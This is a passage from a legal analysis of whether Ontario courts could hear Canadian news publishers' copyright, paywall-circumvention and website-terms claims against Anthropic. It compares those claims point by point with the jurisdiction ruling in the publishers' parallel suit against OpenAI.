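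The hiring was to start in Alberta, which is a problem for the publishers. An employee who meets landowners near Calgary may help to show that Anthropic does business in Alberta, but Ontario's courts need a link to Ontario. The postings would help the publishers there only if some of the staff worked in Ontario or travelled to it regularly. A data centre in Ontario would be strong evidence of presence, but a plan to build one would not be as strong.

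Another announcement has a direct Ontario connection. *Anthropic commits $10M worth of Claude to Canadian research centres* (Hemmadi, 2026) reported that in July Anthropic promised $10 million worth of Claude to Canadian institutions, including the Vector Institute, an AI research centre in Toronto, and two hospitals, CHEO in Ottawa and the Centre for Addiction and Mental Health in Toronto. Anthropic could say that this gift is philanthropy and not business, but it chose to supply its commercial product to named organisations in Ontario. It has presumably made agreements with them, and its staff may have visited to help them use Claude. The publishers' lawyers would want to ask about both.

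Ordinary subscriptions are likely to matter more. Anthropic announced in June 2024 that people and businesses in Canada could use Claude, including through paid plans. Under its 2025 consumer terms, users outside Europe contracted with Anthropic PBC, the group's main company. If that was still the arrangement when the publishers sued, a Toronto subscriber's contract would link that company directly to Ontario. The publishers could get evidence of this cheaply by having someone in Toronto buy a subscription and keep the receipt and the terms.

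Some customers get Claude through another company's cloud platform, such as Amazon's or Google's. Those sales are less useful to the publishers. A Toronto bank that pays Amazon for access to Claude may have its main contract with Amazon. After *H.M.B. Holdings*, a judge may hesitate to treat an independent intermediary's business as Anthropic's own.

Anthropic also runs crawlers. Its 2025 guidance for website owners described ClaudeBot, which collects training material, Claude-User, which fetches pages when a user asks a question, and Claude-SearchBot, which helps with search results. The guidance shows that Anthropic collects material in the same ways as OpenAI, but not that its crawlers copied any particular newspaper. The publishers allege scraping, The Canadian Press reported, and their server logs may support the allegation, since a crawler's page requests normally include its name.

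The table compares these links with those in the OpenAI case. "Unknown" means that public information has not settled the point in this case, and the publishers would have to support it with evidence if Anthropic contested it.

| Link | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Office, staff or subsidiary | The judge relied on none in Ontario | Hiring in Canada from August 2026, starting in Alberta; any office, staff or subsidiary in Ontario unknown |
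| Crawling and retrieval | Collected data from at least some Canadian websites | Runs crawlers for training, search and user requests; the publishers allege that it scraped their sites; extent unknown |
| Services for Ontario users | Offered | Claude open to Canadians since June 2024, with paid plans; number of Ontario subscribers unknown |
| Company that contracts with users | Within the group of six that stayed in the case | Anthropic PBC under the 2025 consumer terms; position in October 2026 unknown |
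| Business and government customers | Offered its products to businesses | Donated Claude to institutions in Toronto and Ottawa; paying business and government customers in Ontario unknown |
| Advertising | Yes | Unknown |
| Trademarks | Yes | Unknown |

Two of the unknowns, whether Anthropic has ever advertised in Ontario and whether it owns a Canadian trademark, matter little because those items on the OpenAI list carried little weight. It would matter much more if the company the publishers sued had no contracts with anyone in the province, but that seems unlikely for Anthropic PBC, given the Canadian launch and the 2025 terms.

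A judge who follows the OpenAI ruling would therefore probably find a good arguable case that Anthropic PBC carries on business in Ontario. Anthropic's best reply is that all its Ontario sales come from San Francisco over the internet, and that the Supreme Court has said three times that a virtual presence is not enough. The publishers could partly answer this with evidence of a physical presence, which would be safer than relying on *Equustek* alone. They should look for employees who live in Ontario, sales staff who visit customers there, and people who went to Toronto or Ottawa to set up the donated service. Even a few regular visits would bring Anthropic closer to the examples in *Van Breda* than OpenAI was on the facts the motion judge used.

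## Whether any copyright infringement took place in Ontario

If an Ontario judge decided that selling Claude online is not carrying on business in the province, the publishers could rely on another connecting factor from *Van Breda*, a tort committed in Ontario. The judge would then have to look at what Anthropic did with the articles, and where.

In 2021, the Divisional Court, a branch of the Superior Court that hears some appeals, adapted this factor to copyright in *Pourshian v. Walt Disney*, a dispute over the film *Inside Out*. It held that the factor in copyright cases is whether the alleged infringement occurred where the plaintiff sued. The motion judge in the OpenAI case followed that decision. *ALAI Copyright* (Sookman, 2026), a review of the year's decisions, reprints much of her reasoning.

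The publishers complain of several kinds of act, and each may have happened somewhere different.

### One article in five steps

A Toronto Star story starts out on a server that the publisher owns or rents. The publisher is entitled to make that copy, so it does not infringe copyright, but the server's location matters because the judge treated sending an article out of Canada as a link. OpenAI conceded only that a small minority of the publishers' websites had been on Canadian servers, in Ontario and Quebec, at least in the earlier years of the period since 2015.

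Next, a crawler requests the page and saves it. Section 3 of the Copyright Act gives the owner the sole right to reproduce a work or any substantial part of it, and saving the whole article plainly falls within that right. Where the copying takes place is less clear. OpenAI argued that its crawling had happened mostly outside Canada, but the judge counted the use of material sent "from or through Canada" as a link to Ontario. She also listed taking articles from Common Crawl as a relevant activity, because academic cloud platforms in several countries, including Canada, store copies of that archive.

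The company then moves the article to an American data centre and adds it to a dataset, probably making more copies on the way. Each copy engages the reproduction right but is in the United States. The judge did not analyse this transfer separately. Under her approach, it would matter only as the endpoint of a transmission that began in Canada.

Training makes at least temporary copies of the article on a large group of specialised computers, which were outside Ontario according to OpenAI's evidence. It is harder to determine whether the finished model also contains copies. Osman, writing on the University of Calgary law faculty's blog, explains that much will depend on whether training retains an author's expression or only analyses it for statistical patterns, because copyright does not protect facts or ideas. The judge mentioned training, together with scraping, as a possible use of material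 sent from Canada, which is a rather indirect link to Ontario.

Finally, a reader in Toronto asks a chatbot about city hall. If the answer repeats several paragraphs of the story, the company has reproduced a substantial part of it and may also have communicated it to the public by telecommunication, another of the owner's exclusive rights. An answer that gives the same facts in new words may do neither. The judge counted sending copyrighted material back into Canada as a link, whether in the answers or in the model.

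The publishers will have difficulty showing that infringement took place in Ontario. The clearest copies, those made by the crawler and those in the datasets, probably ended up on American machines, and it is harder to prove that the answers reaching Toronto infringe copyright.

The judge also moved rather quickly from infringement in Canada to infringement in Ontario. The Copyright Act applies across Canada, so an article sent abroad from Montreal leaves the Act's territory just as one sent from Toronto does. But the connecting factor requires a tort in Ontario, and a transmission from Montreal to Virginia has no connection to that province.

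### The Supreme Court's 2004 decision on internet transmissions

The idea that sending or receiving material in Canada can be enough comes from a Supreme Court decision the judge called *SOCAN*. SOCAN, which collects royalties for composers and music publishers, wanted internet providers to pay for music that Canadians obtained online, including from foreign servers. The Copyright Board, a federal tribunal that sets royalties, had held that a communication occurred in Canada only if the host server was there.

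Most of the Supreme Court judges rejected that rule. They held that the Act can cover a transmission with a real and substantial connection to Canada, and that a court should consider the locations of the content provider, host server, intermediaries and end user. How much each location matters depends on the dispute. Canada may have a sufficient connection as either the source or the destination of the material.

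The short name "SOCAN" is confusing because SOCAN has taken part in several Supreme Court cases. Sookman's 2025 commentary on the OpenAI ruling quotes the passage about the four locations, but its endnote cites *Entertainment Software Association v. SOCAN*, from 2012. The paragraphs that Sookman reprints in his later review show that the judge relied on the 2004 case about internet providers.

The endnote seems to be a slip, but the difference is important. In the 2012 case, the Supreme Court held that a person who downloads a video game containing music receives a copy, and that sending the download does not communicate the music to the public. By the same reasoning, a crawler that downloads an article makes a copy of it, so the case concerns the reproduction right, not the communication right that the Court considered in 2004.

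The four locations are also hard to apply to scraping. The 2004 case was about people who put music online for others to receive. When a crawler copies a newspaper's website, the newspaper is the content provider and the alleged wrongdoer receives the content, whereas Anthropic is the sender when Claude answers a reader.

| Location to consider | Crawler copies an article | Claude answers a reader |
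|---|---|---|
| Content provider | The publisher, in Toronto | Anthropic, in San Francisco |
| Host server | The publisher's server, in Canada or abroad | The data centre running Claude, probably in the United States |
| Intermediary | Networks between the server and the crawler | Networks that include the reader's Canadian internet provider |
| End user | Anthropic's crawler, probably in the United States | The reader, in Toronto |

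The publishers might argue that the content provider's location should count most when a crawler copies their sites. The Federal Court relied on that location in *Matsumoto v. Canuck Eats* (2025), where a food business's addresses helped to show that infringement involving images on its website took place in Canada. But that business was the alleged infringer. Giving the publishers' address the same weight would come close to basing jurisdiction on the plaintiff's location, which *Van Breda* does not allow.

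### The objection that only the new copy's location counts

Sookman objects that the motion judge applied the 2004 test to the wrong right. The Supreme Court used it for communication to the public, and federal courts have since refused to extend it to reproduction. He cites the Federal Court of Appeal's 2010 decision in *Sirius Canada v. CMRRA/SODRAC* and the Federal Court's 2024 decision in *Maier Estate v. Bulger*. On his reading, the only relevant location for reproduction is where the new copy takes material form, so if a crawler takes an article from a server in Toronto and saves it in Virginia, the copying happens in Virginia.

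*Sirius* was about satellite radio services whose programming came from American servers. The judges also held that authorising someone in Canada to make copies abroad does not infringe Canadian copyright, so the publishers could not succeed merely by showing that someone in Ontario had approved copying in the United States.

The Federal Court of Appeal took a similar view of patents in *ProSlide v. WhiteWater* (2026). WhiteWater had developed water slides in Canada, but they were manufactured and assembled abroad. The judges found no infringement, even though the Canadian work was a necessary step. Anthropic could argue that collecting articles from Canada is likewise only a preparatory step towards a model trained elsewhere. The comparison is imperfect because the judges distinguished physical manufacturing from internet transmissions, which can take place "both here and there".

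An Ontario judge does not have to follow the federal courts, but should have a good reason for departing from them. In *Contino v. Olymel* (2025), another Ontario judge wrote that Federal Court decisions on copyright infringement deserve deference because the court specialises in intellectual property. The motion judge did not mention *Sirius* or *Maier Estate*, so her treatment of the crawling is open to criticism.

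The publishers can reply that they need only a good arguable case at this stage, and that OpenAI's own evidence helped to provide one. Its expert, Phil Isaak, thought data was unlikely to pass through or end up in Ontario in most of the scenarios the publishers had proposed, but in one scenario it clearly did. Other witnesses testified that uses of the content other than training mostly happened outside Ontario, so some may have happened in the province.

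This reply is stronger on the facts than on the law. If copying legally occurs only where the new copy is located, evidence that the data passed through a cable in Toronto is irrelevant. A judge could still treat that legal question as unsettled in Ontario and leave it for trial.

The publishers' stronger argument relies on allegations that would place an infringement in Ontario even under *Sirius*. They alleged that OpenAI's models had been reproduced and hosted at a Microsoft data centre in Toronto. If a model contains substantial parts of their articles, installing it there makes a copy in Ontario. They also alleged that OpenAI encouraged users in Toronto to infringe. Any copies those users made would be in Ontario, so the ruling in *Sirius* about authorising foreign copying would not help OpenAI. If an answer communicates an article to the public, the 2004 test applies directly.

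OpenAI argued that the claim was about crawling and training, and that the publishers had not expressly alleged that the models or their outputs were infringing copies. The judge found this reading too narrow. She was right about the models, given the allegation about the Toronto data centre. Her reading was more generous on the outputs, because the paragraphs she quoted mention users infringing the works but give no example of an answer that repeats an article.

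A 2026 Federal Court decision, *Rosenstein v. Queen Productions*, gives the publishers some support on outputs. The court rejected the argument that a copyright claim should be struck out because nothing had happened in Canada. It noted that receiving a transmission in Canada can be a sufficient connection, and that a user who permanently downloads a file engages the reproduction right. This is compatible with *Sirius*, since such a download leaves a copy on a device in Canada. The decision helps the publishers much less with articles sent from Canada to a crawler in the United States.

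The finding against OpenAI is therefore easier to defend for the models and the answers than for the crawling.

### How these links apply to Anthropic's crawling and training

The publishers have some of the best evidence about crawling because they know where they hosted their websites and may have kept server logs. Having offices in Toronto will not be enough to show that the crawling reached Ontario. Many websites use a content delivery network, such as Cloudflare, which keeps copies of pages on servers in many places and usually responds from one near the visitor. A crawler in Virginia might therefore receive a Toronto newspaper's article from a server in Virginia, without the request reaching Ontario. The publishers would need records showing both which company sent the request and which server answered it.

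Training is an even weaker link to Ontario. If Anthropic trained its existing models in the United States, building a data centre in Canada now will not change where that training took place. The Federal Court's ruling in Meta's favour on training done in the United States will also make Anthropic's lawyers more confident on this point.

The claim that OpenAI's models were in a Toronto data centre does not automatically apply to Claude. Amazon and Google, whose cloud platforms offer Claude, have data centres in Canada, but some of these are in Quebec. A copy of Claude on a Montreal server would help the publishers on this factor no more than a newspaper's website hosted there. They would have to show that Anthropic, or a cloud company acting for it, runs Claude in Ontario, and then argue that the model contains their articles.

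### Whether retrieval gives a firmer link

The publishers also complain about retrieval, and in the OpenAI suit that complaint extends to articles behind paywalls, according to Stephens.

If a reader in Toronto asks Claude what the Star reported about this morning's council vote, the copy that Anthropic's system fetches is probably on an American server, so the fetching is no more connected to Ontario than training is. But the system sends its answer directly to the reader, who receives it in Ontario wherever the publisher's servers are.

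Claude's answer still has to contain a substantial part of the article. A two-sentence summary of the vote with a link to the Star would probably communicate only facts. Four paragraphs in the reporter's own words would be much better evidence. The publishers can look for it themselves by asking Claude, from Toronto, about their articles and comparing the answers with the originals.

To rely on the communication right, the publishers would also have to show that Anthropic communicated the article "to the public", although each answer goes to one person. In *Rogers v. SOCAN* (2012), the Supreme Court held that a music service can communicate a song to the public by streaming it separately to each customer who requests it. But a music service sends everyone the same recording, while Claude generates a new answer to each request. The comparison would be stronger if the publishers could show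 that many readers had received the same passages.

Retrieval therefore gives the publishers a firmer link to Ontario than training does, but only if they have answers that reproduce their journalism. Without such answers, they could point only to a copy fetched in the United States and would face the same objection based on *Sirius*.

### Where circumvention happens

The publishers base their circumvention claim on a separate rule in the Copyright Act, which prohibits getting around a technological protection measure, such as encryption or some kinds of paywall, and lets the copyright owner sue. A company can break this rule without making a copy, so *Sirius* does not determine where the breach occurs. The motion judge did not include circumvention in the four groups of activities listed as supporting the claim against OpenAI, which leaves an Ontario judge fairly free to decide where it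 occurs.

Where the circumvention happened probably depends on how the paywall works. If a server in Toronto checks whether a visitor has subscribed, and a crawler bypasses that check to get the full article, the publishers have a good argument that at least part of the circumvention happened in Toronto. With some other paywalls, the server sends the whole article together with a script that hides the text in the visitor's browser. A crawler that saves the text without running the script avoids the paywall on the computer where it runs, which is probably in the United States.

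The publishers know where they installed their controls and can choose to plead the examples with the closest ties to Ontario. Circumvention would be a stronger link to the province than training if they have an example of controls being bypassed on a server there. If they hosted the controls in Virginia, circumvention would lose that advantage, and the answers sent to Toronto readers would again be their better evidence.

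Even if the publishers establish an infringement or circumvention in Ontario, Anthropic can try to rebut the presumption of jurisdiction. The Supreme Court said in *Van Breda* that this would be difficult when the tort took place in the province, but might be possible if the tort spanned several places and only a minor part of it happened there. Anthropic could argue that a few answers in Toronto were a minor part of an operation that copied millions of articles in the United States. The publishers could reply that each answer reproducing an article is a complete infringement, separate from the training. They therefore have good reason to plead retrieval as a separate wrong, because a judge who accepted it could hear the training claims as part of the same case.

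## Whether the publishers' website terms create an Ontario contract

The remaining connecting factor is a contract made in Ontario and connected with the dispute. The publishers accuse Anthropic of breaking their websites' terms of use, so they have to show that Anthropic agreed to those terms. If it did, and the contract was made in Ontario, this factor applies wherever Anthropic trained Claude or its crawler saved the articles. The *Sirius* objection, that copying happens only where the new copy is, would not matter.

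The publishers would still have to show that Anthropic visited their own sites and did not just take their articles from an archive.

### The finding against OpenAI

The publishers alleged that OpenAI had notice of each site's terms and agreed to them by using the site, according to JD Supra's *Canadian News Outlets Seek What Could Amount to Billions From OpenAI*. The motion judge found a good arguable case that the terms bound OpenAI and that OpenAI had broken them by crawling and scraping the sites and using the content commercially. Lenczner Slaght describes several OpenAI companies as parties to Ontario contracts because they had accessed the sites.

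Lawyers call this arrangement a browsewrap agreement. The site's owner posts conditions, often behind a link at the bottom of the page, and treats use of the site as consent. A clickwrap agreement requires the user to click a button accepting the terms, which makes it much harder to dispute that the user agreed.

The judge relied on *Century 21 Canada v. Rogers Communications*, a 2011 decision of the Supreme Court of British Columbia, that province's main trial court. Century 21, a chain of estate agents, had sued Rogers and its subsidiary Zoocasa, which ran a property search site and used a crawler to collect Century 21's listings. The court enforced Century 21's browsewrap terms. In the passage that Sookman quotes, the motion judge said the court did so because the terms were available and the defendants used similar terms on their own website.

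Her summary makes *Century 21* sound broader than it was. Zoocasa knew about the terms and kept collecting listings after Century 21 objected, so the court did not have to bind a company that had never seen the terms. The court awarded only $1,000 for the breach of contract, but the small award would not matter at the jurisdiction stage, where the publishers need a contract and do not have to prove their losses from its breach.

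### Whether a crawler can accept terms

Sookman objects that the judge did not apply the ordinary rules for forming a contract. She did not consider whether OpenAI knew about the terms, how prominently the publishers displayed them, or whether the sites used machine-readable signals to refuse scraping. She also did not explain how a visit by an automated program shows that the company operating it accepted the terms.

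These are fair criticisms, because *Century 21* itself required that analysis. The British Columbia judge said that a website owner must bring its terms to the user's attention, make them available to read and obtain some form of acceptance. He also thought it mattered whether the user was a consumer or a business, and whether it visited once or often. A company that repeatedly crawls news sites for a commercial product is much closer to Zoocasa than to someone reading one article. That makes it more reasonable to expect the company to look for the terms, but does not prove that it found them.

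Under Ontario's Electronic Commerce Act, 2000, two computer programs can form a contract by interacting, even if no person reviews the exchange. Anthropic therefore could not defeat the contract claim merely by showing that no employee was watching when ClaudeBot requested a page. But the Act does not make every page request an acceptance. A crawler usually has to request a page before it can receive any terms on it, and it is hard to see how the first request could accept terms that nobody had yet shown to the crawler or its operator. The publishers have a better argument about later visits.

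Canadian courts judge agreement objectively, by what a party's conduct would convey to a reasonable observer. Sookman cites *Owners, Strata Plan LMS 3905 v. Crystal Square Parking*, a 2020 Supreme Court case in which a condominium corporation had used and paid for parking under an agreement for years. Anthropic could not avoid a contract just by saying it privately never intended to make one. But a crawler makes the same kind of request whether a site's terms are strict, generous or absent, so the request alone is weak evidence that its operator agreed to any particular conditions.

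### The Blacklock's decision

The Federal Court took a stricter view of unseen terms in a 2016 case brought by Blacklock's Reporter, an Ottawa news service with a paywall. Blacklock's sued the government after a subscriber sent some of its articles to officials at the federal finance department. The judge held that a publisher must show that the person it wants to bind knew of the terms when buying access. He added that the publisher could easily ensure this by asking each subscriber to confirm having read and accepted the terms.

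Sookman presents the case as a refusal to enforce a browsewrap agreement. That is a reasonable description of the outcome, but the judge discussed the terms because a deliberate breach of them can be relevant to fair dealing, the copyright exception the government relied on. He did not decide where a contract had been made or whether a crawler had agreed to one. Even so, he stated as a general rule of contract law that people must be aware of terms to be bound by them. If a paying subscriber is not bound by terms that Blacklock's failed to point out, Anthropic has a good argument that a crawler's operator should not be bound either.

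The motion judge did not discuss this decision. It would be a serious obstacle for the publishers at trial, but less of one on a jurisdiction motion, where they need only show a good arguable case that a contract exists. *Century 21* supports them, so they can probably meet that standard unless Anthropic files evidence that nobody responsible for its crawlers knew about the terms. The publishers would then need evidence of notice, such as an email or a record showing that an employee had opened the terms page.

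### Where the contract would be made

To establish jurisdiction through their website terms, the publishers must show that Anthropic agreed to the terms and that the contract was made in Ontario. Under the usual Canadian rule for instant communications, a contract is made where the person who made the offer receives the acceptance. The publishers make the offer by posting their terms, so where the contract was made depends on where they receive the crawler's response.

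The Electronic Commerce Act also helps the publishers because it generally treats an electronic message as received at the recipient's place of business. If a page request counts as acceptance, a publisher with its main office in Toronto can argue that it received the acceptance there, even if the request went to a server in Virginia. That would make the contract factor more useful to the publishers than the copyright factor, for which the server's location can be crucial.

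The same rule makes Anthropic's subscription contracts less useful for this factor. When a Toronto customer accepts Anthropic's terms, Anthropic receives the acceptance, probably in San Francisco. Those subscriptions may still help show that Anthropic does business in Ontario.

### Sinclair v. Venezia Turismo

Even if the publishers prove an Ontario contract, Anthropic can argue that the contract is too weak a link to give the court jurisdiction. The Supreme Court of Canada accepted such an argument in 2025 in *Sinclair v. Venezia Turismo*, a case about a water-taxi accident in Venice.

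An Ontario man, Duncan Sinclair, had arranged a European trip for his family through a concierge service that came with his American Express card. After the accident, the Sinclairs sued Amex Canada and several Italian companies in Ontario, arguing that the Amex contract gave the court jurisdiction over the Italian companies. The first judge agreed and dismissed those companies' motion, according to *Van Breda Revisited* (2025), a York University commentary. The Court of Appeal reversed that ruling, and the Supreme Court upheld the reversal by five votes to four, as Rhydderch notes in *A Trip Abroad, a Lawsuit at Home*.

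Justice Côté, writing for the majority, considered three possible contracts. Torys' *Supreme Court clarifies test for taking jurisdiction over defendants outside Canada* (2025) explains that she accepted that the cardholder agreement was an Ontario contract connected with the dispute. But the Italian companies rebutted the presumption of jurisdiction because the agreement did not create a real and substantial connection between the dispute and Ontario. The law firm WeirFoulds adds that the family's contractual relationships with Amex did not require the Italian companies to be involved.

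The Court had accepted a looser connection in *Van Breda*. The injured woman's partner had agreed with an Ontario travel business to give tennis lessons at Club Resorts' hotel in exchange for accommodation for them both. Club Resorts had not signed that agreement, but the agreement was the reason the couple were at its hotel. After *Sinclair*, a plaintiff has to explain more carefully how the contract links the particular defendant to the province. Livingstone, Irwin and Moghaddam (2025), in *SCC Clarifies Contract-Based Jurisdiction in Cross-Border Disputes*, read the decision as narrowing the factor and making the presumption easier to rebut.

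The publishers say that Anthropic agreed to their terms by visiting their sites, whereas the Italian companies in *Sinclair* had no part in the Amex customers' contract. The publishers also claim breach of those terms, so the contract is closely connected with the dispute. If the contract exists, *Sinclair* is therefore of only limited help to Anthropic.

Anthropic's better argument is that the publishers alone created the contractual link to Ontario. Cambridge LLP (2025) reads *Sinclair* as requiring a connection based on the defendant's conduct and relationships, not the plaintiff's location or contracts arranged by the plaintiff alone. The publishers wrote their terms without negotiating with Anthropic. If posting terms is enough, any Toronto website could create Ontario jurisdiction over every visitor, from any country. The publishers can answer that Anthropic chose to send its crawler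 and use the articles commercially, but that answer is much stronger if they can show Anthropic knew about the terms.

Lenczner Slaght notes that *Sinclair* also supports the rule that a court must examine each defendant separately, with possible exceptions for agency, fraud, improper purpose or a conspiracy under one controlling mind. So even if the company that operates ClaudeBot has a contract with the Toronto Star, that contract would not normally give an Ontario court jurisdiction over the company's shareholders or sister companies.

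### The publishers' terms

To support their contract claim, the publishers should identify the exact wording of each site's terms on the dates Anthropic's crawlers visited. A clause banning automated access would cover the crawling itself. A clause limiting readers to personal, non-commercial use would leave more room for argument about when the breach happened, since Anthropic might download an article in one month and train a commercial model on it in another. The publishers cannot use a ban on AI training added in 2024 to prove that a crawler broke the terms in 2022.

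Website terms often specify which law governs them and which courts will hear disputes. A clause choosing Ontario law would support the publishers' argument that the contract belongs in Ontario, though it would not establish where the contract was made. A clause in which visitors accept the jurisdiction of Ontario's courts would help more, because it could give the court jurisdiction by consent, without a connecting factor. But the publishers would first have to show that Anthropic had accepted the terms. Neither Sookman nor Lenczner Slaght mentions such a clause in describing the OpenAI ruling, so the judge probably did not rely on one.

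### Anthropic's terms and its crawler policy

Anthropic's 2025 consumer terms prohibited users from crawling or scraping its services, and from accessing them with bots or scripts except through its programming interface or with its permission. Under *Century 21*, the publishers can use these terms to counter any claim by Anthropic that it did not expect newspapers to restrict scraping too.

Anthropic's own terms show that it understood scraping restrictions in general, but not that it had read the Globe and Mail's. Customers also normally accept Anthropic's terms when they create an account, while the publishers want to bind Anthropic even though its crawler may have visited their sites without an account. Anthropic can therefore consistently argue that its customers agreed to its terms and that it did not agree to the publishers'.

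Anthropic's 2025 guidance for website owners said its bots obeyed robots.txt, a file that tells crawlers which parts of a site to avoid. Owners could block ClaudeBot, Claude-User and Claude-SearchBot separately. The guidance also said the bots would not try to get past CAPTCHAs, the tests websites use to tell people from programs.

In the media company Ziff Davis's American suit against OpenAI, the judge compared robots.txt to a "keep off the grass" sign and held that it did not effectively control access to the articles (Sookman, 2025, *Ziff Davis v OpenAI key copyright litigation ruling*). That hurts a circumvention claim, but a contract claim needs notice rather than a barrier, and robots.txt can give notice. If a publisher disallowed ClaudeBot in its robots.txt file and its server logs show that ClaudeBot collected articles anyway, Anthropic would have trouble saying it did not know that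 the publisher objected.

However, a standard robots.txt instruction is an objection rather than an offer, because it tells a crawler not to enter without setting out conditions that its operator can accept by entering. The publishers would have a better argument if the file also linked to their terms. If they did not block ClaudeBot, Anthropic could say that it had followed the only instructions its crawler was built to read.

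### Earlier warnings

A letter from the publishers enclosing their terms and asking Anthropic to stop would be the best evidence of notice. If ClaudeBot kept visiting after that, the facts would closely resemble those in *Century 21*.

Without a letter, the publishers could point to earlier disputes. In June 2025 Reddit sued Anthropic in California, alleging that Anthropic had scraped Reddit's site in breach of the user agreement. Anthropic then had to consider the same type of contract claim that the Canadian publishers now make. Lenczner Slaght's list of Canadian AI cases from 2025 also includes proposed class actions, one of them against Anthropic, but these are less useful because they mainly alleged copyright infringement. They would have put Anthropic on notice about using copyrighted material, but not necessarily about the terms on a newspaper's website.

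The publishers' own claim against OpenAI, public since November 2024, is more specific because it identifies the publishers and their objection to scraping under their terms of use. In November 2025, an Ontario judge found it arguable that the terms bound an AI company. A judge could reasonably infer that Anthropic's lawyers followed a case against its main competitor, though direct evidence that they did would be stronger.

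They should therefore rely mainly on visits after those dates and before they sued in October 2026. These visits would not make earlier crawling a breach of contract. But an arguable contract from that period could still give the court jurisdiction over the whole case, including the claims about older training data, unless Anthropic showed that the contract was too weak a link to Ontario.

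## Whether the case belongs in a US court instead

If the publishers establish any one of these connecting factors, Anthropic will have two arguments left, both of which OpenAI tried and lost. It can try to rebut the presumption of jurisdiction or ask the judge to leave the case to a US court under *forum non conveniens*.

### Showing that the link is too weak

The Supreme Court gave examples in *Van Breda* of how a defendant can rebut the presumption. If the plaintiff relies on a contract made in the province, the defendant can show that the contract has little or nothing to do with the subject of the litigation. If the plaintiff relies on the defendant's business there, the defendant can show that the dispute is unrelated to that business. For instance, an airline that sells tickets in Toronto could argue that those sales are unrelated to a dispute over the lease of its Paris office.

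Defendants sometimes succeed in challenging jurisdiction. Mondaq's *Court of Appeal Summaries* (2023) describes *Burr v. Tecumseh Products*, a claim over a defective ventilator. The Court of Appeal for Ontario held that even if an Ontario contract counted as a connecting factor, the companies that objected had rebutted the presumption of jurisdiction.

Lenczner Slaght reports that OpenAI failed because the motion judge found that its links to Ontario, taken together, were not weak. Sookman says this finding rested heavily on the Supreme Court's 2004 decision about internet transmissions. If that decision does not apply to copying, the finding has less support. But the judge could have reached the same result without it. OpenAI was selling people in Ontario the product it had allegedly built from the publishers' articles, so the dispute was related to its business there.

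The same goes for Claude subscriptions. Anthropic would have a stronger argument if the publishers relied on its physical activities in Canada to answer the objection that its presence there is purely virtual. Hiring people to find data centre sites has no obvious connection to copying newspaper articles. The publishers would do better to rely on staff who sell or support Claude.

### The test for sending a case elsewhere

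Under *forum non conveniens*, a court that has jurisdiction normally exercises it. Anthropic had to show that the American court was clearly more appropriate, so if the two were about equally suitable, the case would stay in Ontario. The motion judge did not think the question was close, and found that the factors favoured Ontario both individually and collectively.

Other defendants have won on this ground. In *John v. Barrick Gold*, Tanzanian plaintiffs sued a mining company in Ontario and argued that its head office was in Toronto. Barrick answered that most of the witnesses were in Tanzania, according to the Court of Appeal for Ontario's 2026 decision. The law firm McCarthy Tétrault's *Defending Global Claims at Home* concludes from the ruling that Ontario courts may decline a case even when the defendant has a presence in Canada, and that expert evidence about the other country's courts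 can be decisive. Anthropic could use the second point, but the facts of *Barrick* help it much less, because the plaintiffs there were foreigners suing over events abroad, while the publishers are Canadian companies suing over Canadian works.

### Witnesses and documents

OpenAI's engineers and technical records were mostly in the United States. According to Carters' *Jurisdictional Ruling Opens Door for Canadian Copyright Claims Against AI Companies* (2026), the judge responded that modern litigation tools reduce the practical burden of a cross-border case. She also noted that the plaintiffs were Canadian and claimed to have suffered their losses in Canada. Those facts cannot create jurisdiction under *Van Breda*, but a judge can weigh them at this stage.

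Her answer works well for Anthropic's own documents and staff, but less well for people outside the company. Anthropic would have to hand over its training records in either country, and its lawyers could do that electronically. But an Ontario judge cannot order a former Anthropic engineer in San Francisco to testify. She can ask an American court for help, and a federal statute allows but does not require US judges to order people in their district to give evidence for a foreign case. Anthropic would have a better argument on this factor if it could name important witnesses who had left and would not cooperate than if it said only that its engineers live in California.

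The publishers would have their own witnesses in Ontario. They have to prove who owns millions of articles, how their paywalls worked, what their website terms said and how much money they lost.

### Governing law and Canadian plaintiffs

OpenAI argued that an American court was the better place to resolve new legal questions about AI development. According to Carters, the judge found that Canadian and Ontario law governed most of the claims, and an Ontario judge knows that law better than a California judge, who would need expert evidence about it.

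The publishers influenced this factor by choosing what to plead, which makes it less neutral than it looks. They sued under the Canadian Copyright Act, so Canadian law governs the claim, even if the Act turns out not to cover much of the copying. In California they would probably have to rely on American copyright law for copies made there, and the factor would then favour California.

The judge also held that the fair and efficient working of the legal system favours letting Canadian authors of Canadian works sue foreign companies in Canada for breaches of Canadian law. She limited this to defendants over whom the court has jurisdiction, but a court considers this question only after finding jurisdiction, so the limit excludes no one. Her reasoning would therefore help almost any Canadian copyright owner, however inconvenient the case is for the defendant. The Supreme Court warned judges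 in *Van Breda* against leaning too instinctively towards their own courts, and Anthropic could fairly ask a judge to give this consideration less weight.

### Parallel cases and conflicting judgments

Twelve copyright suits against OpenAI were pending in federal courts in California and New York when the company asked to have them brought together in California, according to *In re OpenAI*, a 2025 order of the US Judicial Panel on Multidistrict Litigation. The panel brought them together in New York instead. Wolanski and Taillieu report that the motion judge nevertheless found no parallel proceedings in the United States. She must have meant that none of the American suits dealt with the Canadian publishers' claims.

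The risk of different outcomes did not persuade her either. The Canadian Press (2025) quotes her as saying that similar claims under different laws in two countries are "not a reason to block the claims in one jurisdiction from proceeding". That seems right. If a New York court finds that training on American articles is lawful under US law and a Toronto court finds that training on Canadian articles is unlawful under Canadian law, OpenAI can obey both rulings. The judgments would conflict only if the two courts decided the same claim between the same parties.

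Anthropic has less American litigation to point to, and none of it comes from newspapers. PayAuthors describes the Ontario claim as the first against Anthropic by news organisations rather than book authors or music publishers. The main American cases are all in California:

- In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a group of authors sued over the use of their books. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup held that training Claude on books was fair use but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle, about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 books, and Alsup gave the settlement preliminary approval that September.
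- Concord, Universal and other music publishers sued over song lyrics in 2023. In March 2025 a judge refused their request for an early order restricting Anthropic's use of the lyrics. In January 2026 music publishers brought a second suit, which covers more than 20,000 songs.
- Reddit's suit over its user agreement is the closest to the publishers' contract claim.

A San Francisco judge who has handled one of the US cases may understand Claude's training data better than a Toronto judge would. But none of those cases will decide whether the Toronto Star's terms of use bound Anthropic or whether the Globe and Mail owns a particular article.

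The Toronto court hearing the OpenAI case may decide very similar questions. The same four publishers are suing there over many of the same articles and under similar terms of use. If Anthropic's case went to California, courts in both countries would have to decide who owned the same archive. The technical evidence about Claude and ChatGPT will differ, and Anthropic is entitled to its own defence. But Anthropic is in a weaker position on this factor than OpenAI was.

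### Fair use, fair dealing and what each side would gain

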